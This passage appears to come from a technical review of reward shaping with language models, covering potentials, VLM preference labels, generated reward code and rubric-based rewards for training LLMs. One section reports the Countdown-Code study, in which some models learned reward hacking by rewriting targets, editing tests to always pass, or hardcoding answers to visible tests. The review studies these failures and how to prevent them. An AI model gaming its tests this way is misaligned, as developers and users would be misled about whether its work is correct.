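The potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends, but a language model will naturally give a completed task a high score. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a learned potential does not automatically meet this condition, so the programmer has to impose it.

Hounwanou and colleagues seem to have left out the requirement that the potential be zero at the end in their three-state check. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a value of 0.71 for the start. That equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, where the 0.81 can only come from a potential of 1 at the end. The omission did no harm in that case, but with a potential of −2 at the end and 0 elsewhere, going to the goal would be worth −0.72, less than the −0.47 for moving back and forth between the other two states. Clamped scores cannot be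 negative, so the practical danger is that a bad ending gets a high score, for instance if the model gives 0.9 to a lava square because it is next to the goal.

They also warn that the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the model's answers are out of range or malformed. This is too cautious for out-of-range answers, because the clamped scores are still a valid potential. If the model answers in percentages, for example, 60 and 90 both become 1 after clamping, and the agent loses some guidance. An answer without a number is more of a problem if the program skips the shaping reward for that step, because one score is then never subtracted and another may be subtracted without having been added. Reusing the last valid score keeps the terms cancelling.

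### A DoorKey experiment without shaping

Hounwanou and colleagues ran their system on the 6×6 DoorKey grid with c set to 0, because calling a 14-billion-parameter language model twice per step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. The experiment therefore tested only the plans and subgoals.

After 30,000 steps, agents with subgoals succeeded 9.3% of the time and plain PPO agents succeeded 28.1% of the time, with three runs each and overlapping confidence intervals. The agents with subgoals never got past the first subgoal. The model wrote steps such as "Turn left to face east again", while the completion check searched for phrases such as "unlock the door". In a separate test on 20 MiniGrid tasks, the model's plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals that the researchers had listed, and contained an average of 5.3 subgoals that were not on the list.

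Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained agents with shaping based on language-model plans. On a 3×3 DoorKey grid, where the plans were sequences of single moves, none of four models wrote a working plan unaided, and only GPT-3.5 found one when a program rejected impossible moves. Shaping based on incomplete move-by-move plans did not help. In three larger tasks, the potential was the number of subgoals achieved, and even a plan with one correct subgoal out of four or five sped up Q-learning. The formula they give for these tasks leaves out γ, so the exact guarantee does not apply.

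### Comparing images

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision-language model, and never ask it for a number. Their system, VLM-PBRS, works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without guidance, and the system saves images of what happens.
2. The system draws 20 random pairs of images. For each pair, the model describes what the images have in common and how they differ, and then answers which is closer to the goal, or that there is no difference.
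3. A small neural network learns a number r for each image, so that the preferred images get higher numbers.
4. The agent trains with the new potential for 4,000 steps, and the system returns to step 2.

The network treats the probability that image i is better than image j as

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

The potential is 0.9 × sigmoid(r), except in terminal states, where it is 0. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the potential does not need clamping. The factor 0.9 keeps every potential below the goal reward of 1, so a step that ends the task at the goal still has a positive total reward. A run of a million steps needs only about 5,000 comparisons.

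The agent learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old steps stored in a replay buffer. Whenever the potential changes, VLM-PBRS recalculates the shaping rewards in the buffer. Bahrpeyma explains that this is safe only if it recalculates both potentials in each step. Updating the arrival score but keeping the old departure score would repeat the 0.6 and 0.4 mistake. Even when both are updated, the agent is learning from a reward that keeps changing, and the theorem doesn't show how well that works.

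### Results with unreliable labels

Müller and Kudenko tested VLM-PBRS on four Meta-World tasks for a robot arm and three tasks in a simulated kitchen, with five runs per method. They compared it with the sparse task reward alone, a dense reward written by people, and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned numbers directly as a reward. They added the task reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. They used small models with 16 and 8 billion parameters, and measured how often the labels were right on pairs of images from expert policies. Always choosing the image in the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

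| Task | Correct labels | As a potential, compared with the task reward alone | Directly as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Better | About as good as the potential |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Could fall below the task reward alone |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Could fall below the task reward alone |
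| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Better | About as good as the potential |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Better | Interfered with learning |

On the button task, VLM-PBRS learned faster than agents with the human-written dense reward, but in the kitchen it was slower and less reliable. The burner task gives the strongest evidence for the potential form, because labels that were 70% accurate still misled agents that received them directly. However, RL-VLM-F was at some disadvantage because it was designed for a more careful two-stage labelling process and for tasks that have no task reward.

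The labels also had a strong order bias. On the drawer task, the model selected the second image in 9,335 of 10,000 comparisons. Because VLM-PBRS draws pairs in random order, this bias mostly brings the potentials closer together and does not favour particular states.

To test how much the model's accuracy matters, the researchers replaced its labels on the door task with correct ones and flipped a fixed share of them, with 20 runs per setting. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the labels were right. When less than half were right, agents tended to start more slowly than those with the task reward alone. But even when every label was wrong, they eventually learned the task and did better than agents without shaping.

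Entirely wrong advice surprisingly helped, and the researchers suggest that it may have made exploration more efficient. When r is 0, the network gives a potential of about 0.45 everywhere. This has an effect similar to starting the Q-values too high, which alone encourages an agent to try new things. A comparison with a constant potential would show how much of the benefit comes from the labels, but the paper doesn't include one.

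### Potentials written as code

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o writes the potential as a Python function before training. The code always gives the same state the same score, and training needs no further calls to GPT-4o. The function divides the task into stages and returns the number of completed stages plus the progress in the current one. The agent receives the resulting shaping reward and a bonus for success, along with an embedding of the current stage's description.

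This method outperformed free-form rewards from Text2Reward on almost all of the 15 robot-arm tasks. On two of the hardest, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. For seven of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues reused reward functions published with Text2Reward, which may be weaker than what GPT-4o would write. They also did not compare their method with a search like Eureka's.

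In another test, they used the progress score itself as the reward at every step. The agents' total reward rose during training while their success rate fell. The paper's sample code for picking up an object and moving it to a goal suggests how this can happen. The score rises to almost 3 as the object approaches the goal, then drops to 1 when it arrives, because GPT-4o set the final value to 1 instead of counting the completed stages. An agent rewarded with this score therefore gets more per step for holding the object just short of the goal than for finishing.

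When the same faulty function is used as a potential, finishing the task remains optimal. The function still gives bad guidance, because the step that takes the potential from 2.9 to 1 has a shaping reward of 0.99 × 1 − 2.9 = −1.91. The code also has an error in the first stage, where it uses the hand's current position to calculate both the starting distance and the present distance. Progress therefore stays at 0 until the object moves, so the agent gets no help in reaching the object.

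### Progress estimates on real robots

A robot with only cameras cannot run code that reads exact positions. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a vision-language model on about 3,400 hours of video to compare two moments of a task. The model estimates what fraction of the remaining work was done between them or, if the task went backwards, what fraction of the earlier progress was lost. Total progress therefore stays between 0 and 1. From 0.6, for example, an estimate of +0.5 leads to 0.8 and an estimate of −0.5 leads to 0.3.

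These estimates can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. *RARM* (2026) notes that progress models can give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore offer an optional check that estimates progress once from the start and once back from the goal. The more the two estimates disagree, the less the system changes its previous score.

After the model received one demonstration of a new task, a robot's success rate rose from almost 0 to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) also gives the model the history of the current attempt and reports 71 successes in 80 real-world insertions.

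### Invariance or free-form code

Hounwanou and colleagues recommend that anyone who shapes rewards with a language model should use the potential form or explain why not. This is sound advice for a task like DoorKey, where the task reward is correct and causes trouble only because it is sparse. One generated reward made walking in circles optimal, which a potential cannot do.

The best reason not to follow the advice is that a task may have no correct reward yet. There was no reward formula for a hopper's backflip, so free-form code from Text2Reward could define the movement as well as guide learning. A potential could not have defined it, because potentials leave the task's optimal behavior unchanged. For the same reason, a potential would not fix a flawed task reward, such as one in HumanoidBench that robots could earn by flailing. A potential also cannot make the DoorKey agent return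 the key, even if the plan includes that as a subgoal, unless the designer also changes the task reward.

The other drawback is slower learning. Bad potentials act like bad starting values in a Q-table, which the agent has to unlearn, and the guarantee doesn't help if training ends before it does. Suppose the model assigns 0.9 to the squares around a locked door when the agent has no key, although their true value is 0.3. With γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, lowering one entry to 0.3 takes about 1,100 updates. Ten squares, four directions and five actions make 200 entries, which need about 220,000 updates in total, more than seven times the length of the DoorKey experiment.

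The scale of the potential matters too. In their earlier work, Müller and Kudenko showed that with a goal reward of 1 and Q-values that start at 0, all potentials should lie between 0 and 1. If a designer sets c to 2 and the model scores the open door at 0.9, the step to the goal has a total reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Reaching the goal is still optimal, but the agent's first success lowers its Q-value for the step that reached the goal.

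Free-form reward code can also waste a training run, but a search like Eureka's discards candidates that do badly. The same search could generate potentials instead of whole rewards. It would use the task score to discard potentials that slow learning, and no potential could introduce a loophole that the task reward did not already have.

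## Fixed checks and generated criteria in training language models

The agent in reinforcement learning can itself be a language model. Developers often train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems or following instructions. They can base the reward on a fixed check, such as a unit test, or on criteria that another language model writes.

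The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. In a common form of this training, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four responses pass a test, and passing gives a reward of 1, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. If all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt, much like a DoorKey agent that never reaches the goal. The model also learns nothing if all four pass, even if one is much better than the others.

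### Rewards from tests and exact answers

A program can check a model's final answer to a maths problem against a known correct answer, and it can check code by running tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers. Besides tests and other tools, researchers use similarity to a reference solution and scores from learned evaluators. The choice of reward depends mostly on what a program can check. Tests suit code generation and repair, but a code-completion model often writes a fragment that cannot run on its own, so researchers reward it for matching the original code.

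Tests give a sparse reward, and some systems make it denser by adding scores for similarity to a reference program. Suppose the reward is the sum of a test result (0 or 1) and two similarity scores between 0 and 1. A program that fails the test but closely resembles the reference, scoring 0.9 on each similarity measure, gets 1.8. A correct program written in a different style, scoring 0.3 on each, gets only 1.6. Masud and colleagues therefore advise against sums in which other scores can make up for a failed test. A safer design counts the other scores only when the program passes the test.

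That design still depends on the test being sound. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model can tamper with the test. The model must combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, it can make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 as 83 − 10 − 96/6. It gets one Python file for the solution and another containing the test, and it returns edited versions of both.

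The training reward depends on whether the returned test passes. A separate check, not used in training, compares the solution with the original numbers and target. A response counts as reward hacking if it passes the returned test but fails the separate check. The DoorKey agent could hack its reward in a similar way if it were able to rewrite the code that checks whether it has reached the goal.

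### A trace of bad examples

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly on this reward. Six improved at the task without learning to exploit the test. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned reward hacking. Qwen2.5-3B hacked the reward in about 60% of its final responses, always by changing the target. In the example above, it failed to find the solution, calculated 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, and replaced the target of 57 with 175.

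Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate responses from a stronger one. The researchers collected 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for instance by making the test always return "True". The filter used the same flawed test as the reward, so it kept these responses and discarded ones that failed without cheating.

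After imitating this data, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then made cheating far more common in several of them. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned to cheat with reinforcement learning alone, cheated in 96% of its final responses, nearly always by rewriting the test. Qwen3-8B changed similarly, but Llama 3.1-8B stayed near 0% and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

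When the researchers removed the cheating responses from the training data and retrained Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. This is the best evidence that those responses caused the cheating.

They also varied the share of cheating responses in sets of 2,000 examples. Three small models generally started cheating earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. With a share of 5%, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19%, compared with 60% with no examples. A few bad examples among many good ones may therefore be less harmful for a model that would have found the loophole anyway.

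After this training, the models also cheated more often on other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They used another language model to identify solutions written only to pass the visible tests, such as a function that returns 6 for the list in the first test and 14 for the list in the second. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated this way rose from 3% before any of the training to 38% after it. On a harder set of problems, the share reached 14%.

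Telling Qwen2.5-7B not to touch the test reduced cheating but also hurt its ability to solve the problems. With the stricter wording, it stopped solving them entirely. Penalizing cheating worked better. The researchers gave a cheating response a reward of 1 − p instead of 1, with p between 0.25 and 0.75. Cheating fell below 20% and the model kept improving at the task, even though a model that cannot solve a problem still gains by cheating. Even at p = 0.75, cheating earns 0.25, while an honest failure earns 0.

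The cheating was easy to detect because it required editing a file. Khalifa and colleagues also recommend keeping the test in a file that the model cannot change. This would stop both kinds of tampering if the program also kept the original numbers and target, but it would not stop solutions that memorise the visible tests. Exact-answer checks in maths have no comparable loophole, but they can't distinguish a well-reasoned correct answer from a lucky or rambling one.

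### Criteria for each prompt

No test can decide whether a condolence note is tactful. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had language models write a separate set of criteria for each of about 13,000 prompts. The prompts covered instruction following, writing and decisions with incomplete information. For each prompt, the system works as follows:

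1. A small model classifies the task, for example as creative writing or decision support.
2. GPT-5 writes a list of criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3.
3. Another model picks out requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, and writes Python code to check them.
4. During training, a judge model marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 or 0. In a separate call, it rates the whole response from 0 to 10.

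Steps 1 to 3 happen once, before training, and the same criteria apply to every response to a given prompt. As in Eureka, a language model designs the reward, but here it receives no training results and does not revise the reward.

Suppose the prompt asks for a condolence note of at most 100 words that includes the word "garden". Three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the judge marks them "yes", "part" and "no". The criteria score is then (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 0.67. The note is short enough but leaves out "garden", so the code score is 0.5. The judge rates the whole note 8 out of 10, or 0.8. The reward is

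(criteria + code + α × overall) / (2 + α),

which is 0.66 at the start of training, when α is 1. The weight α falls steadily to 0 over 800 steps, because an overall rating is less useful once all the responses are fairly good. The same note would then get 0.58.

The method is flexible. If a user also wants the note to mention a particular memory, the system can write new criteria from the longer prompt. But the formula is the kind of sum that Masud and colleagues warn about, so good writing can partly make up for a broken word limit. GPT-5's criteria also may not match what the user wanted.

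### Gains and a blinded comparison

Weng and colleagues trained four models, whose average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. To find out how much the reward itself mattered, they trained one of them, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with different rewards but the same prompts and settings. The table also shows how well each reward ranked existing responses on RewardBench 2, a test that involves no training:

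| Reward | Ranking score | Average benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 40.3 |
| Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences | 84.1 | 44.2 |
| Criteria only | 77.0 | 47.2 |
| Criteria and overall rating | 84.7 | 47.8 |
| Criteria, overall rating and code | 85.1 | 49.9 |

The ranking scores are a poor guide to the training results. Skywork ranked responses much better than the criteria alone, but training with it produced a weaker model. Adding the overall rating raised the ranking score by 7.7 points but improved the trained model by only 0.6. Adding code raised the ranking score only slightly but improved the trained model by 2.1 points.

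This is partly because two of the three benchmarks in the last column test explicit instructions, many of which a program can check. On the third, which tests writing, Skywork's model scored 58.7, compared with 57.9 for criteria only and 59.3 for the full reward. The generated criteria therefore had little advantage over a conventional reward model on writing.

Language models also graded the writing benchmarks, so Weng and colleagues had three human annotators compare responses to 150 prompts. Each pair had one response from the DeepSeek model before training and one from after, and the annotators didn't know which was which. By majority vote, the trained model won 50.7% of the comparisons, tied 40.7% and lost 8.7%. Four language models chose ties less often, giving the trained model 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses.

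People clearly preferred the trained model, but the comparison does not show whether they would prefer it to a model trained with Skywork or another reward. The DeepSeek model also had the lowest average of the four before training, so it may have been the easiest to improve. Weng and colleagues describe the test as a small diagnostic check, and the annotators were volunteers from their own circle rather than experts.

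### Accurate judgments and useful rewards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, examined the gap between good judgments and good training more directly. They trained two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions that came with criteria. A judge model marked each criterion true or false in one version and gave a rating from 0 to 10 in the other. A larger model graded the results on four sets of questions.

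Ratings led to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b. But this judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy.

The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties. Suppose a group of eight responses has six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied, and the rewards give training no basis for favoring any of the six best responses over the others. If one of those six mentions a drug's side effects in passing and another explains them fully, a judge that answers true or false may mark both "true", while a judge that gives ratings could score them 6 and 9. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings.

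Random numbers would also break ties, so differences between ratings are useful only if they reflect differences in quality. Ratings were more consistent than verdicts when the judge repeated the same judgment, which suggests that they were not just noise. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, for example if the judge always favours longer answers.

The evidence for ratings is modest. If the two formats were equally good, one of them would win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons by chance almost half the time. Many of the differences were also smaller than the spread between training runs. The labels used to measure accuracy came from a majority vote of three language models, one of which also graded the trained models.

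Telling the judge to give its verdict before its explanation led to the best or joint-best result in 12 of 16 settings. Checking all the criteria in one call took less computation but led to worse models in 10 of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list.

### Reasoning quality as a potential

Exact-answer checks create the same kind of tie, because every correct answer gets a reward of 1. Another team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, tried to break these ties by scoring the reasoning. A language model compared pairs of reasoning texts that had both reached the correct answer, and judged whether they were sound, well organised and free of repetition. From 103,000 such comparisons, a smaller model learned to give any reasoning text a score.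 The reward for a response is

r = v × (1 − α + αq),

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the reasoning score converted to a number between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer therefore gets 0, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1, so good reasoning cannot make up for a wrong answer.

This raised average scores for three models by 2.0 to 3.9 points, in both science and maths, compared with rewarding correctness alone. Zhang and colleagues state that the new reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Their proof treats the reasoning score as a potential, which changes as the model writes.

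Consider a correct response written in three parts, with no discounting. The potential starts at 0 for the question alone and ends at the final score, here 0.9:

| Text so far | Potential | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 | |
| First part | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| First two parts | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Complete response | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Total | | 0.9 |

The intermediate scores cancel, so the program only needs to score the complete response. But policy invariance requires a potential of 0 at the end of an episode. The last step should then give 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, for a total of 0. Zhang and colleagues' derivation instead keeps 0.9 as the final potential, so the total depends on which response the model wrote.

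The new reward changes which policies are optimal. For example, if two correct responses have reasoning scores of 0.5 and 0.9, both get a reward of 1 for correctness alone, so always writing either one is optimal. Under the new reward they get 0.90 and 0.98, so only always writing the second is optimal. Still, if the model can learn to answer every question correctly, the best policy under the new reward will do so.

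Real models have limits, and may have to trade accuracy for style. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 80% of the time with a score of 0.5, and another is right 75% of the time with a score of 0.9. If a correct answer earns 0.90 with the first and 0.98 with the second, their average rewards are 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 and 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735, so training favours the less accurate one.

Setting the final potential to 0 would restore the guarantee but make the reasoning score useless in this setup. The algorithm uses one total reward per response, and the shaping part of that total would be the same for every response to a question, so subtracting the group average would remove it. The bonus can therefore improve training only because it lacks the property claimed in the theorem.

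Another gap in the proof is that it multiplies the potential by v, although an unfinished response does not yet have a correct or incorrect answer. The same first half can lead to either, so this potential is not a function of the text so far.

The small α also protects less than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two correct responses with rewards of 0.90 and 0.98, the advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for a wrong response and a correct one with rewards of 0 and 1. Weng and colleagues left out this division because it can exaggerate tiny differences between similar responses.

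*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) makes a similar mistake about the end of an episode. Its proof sketch correctly reduces the shaping reward to terms for the initial and final states, but then treats those terms as independent of the policy, even though the final state contains the response the policy generated.

### Evidence from robots and grid worlds

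The mathematics of potentials applies unchanged to text, as the missing zero at the end of a response shows. A language model's state contains the whole response so far, so a reward can depend on the order of earlier steps without the extra memory of a reward machine that grid worlds can require.

Results about how often agents exploit a reward are less likely to carry over from grid worlds to language models. An untrained DoorKey agent can only find a loophole by chance, while a language model starts with habits learned from other text. In Countdown-Code, fewer than 200 examples made the difference between almost no cheating and almost constant cheating in one model. Grid-world experiments with untrained agents cannot reveal this risk.

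The success of searches like Eureka's is also hard to repeat in training language models, because each training run takes far more computation. Eureka's whole search took under 192 GPU-hours. A single training run in Weng and colleagues' experiments took between 672 and 1,728 GPU-hours, not counting the computation for the rewards. Testing 80 sets of criteria with one such run each would take at least about 54,000 GPU-hours.

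Shorter runs or smaller models would take less compute, but someone would still need a trustworthy task score to choose the best candidate. Countdown-Code has one, since a program can check the arithmetic. For a condolence note, the score would probably come from another language model, and automated judges can be least reliable on the best candidates, where accuracy matters most. BIRD found this when a vision-language model rated robot policies.
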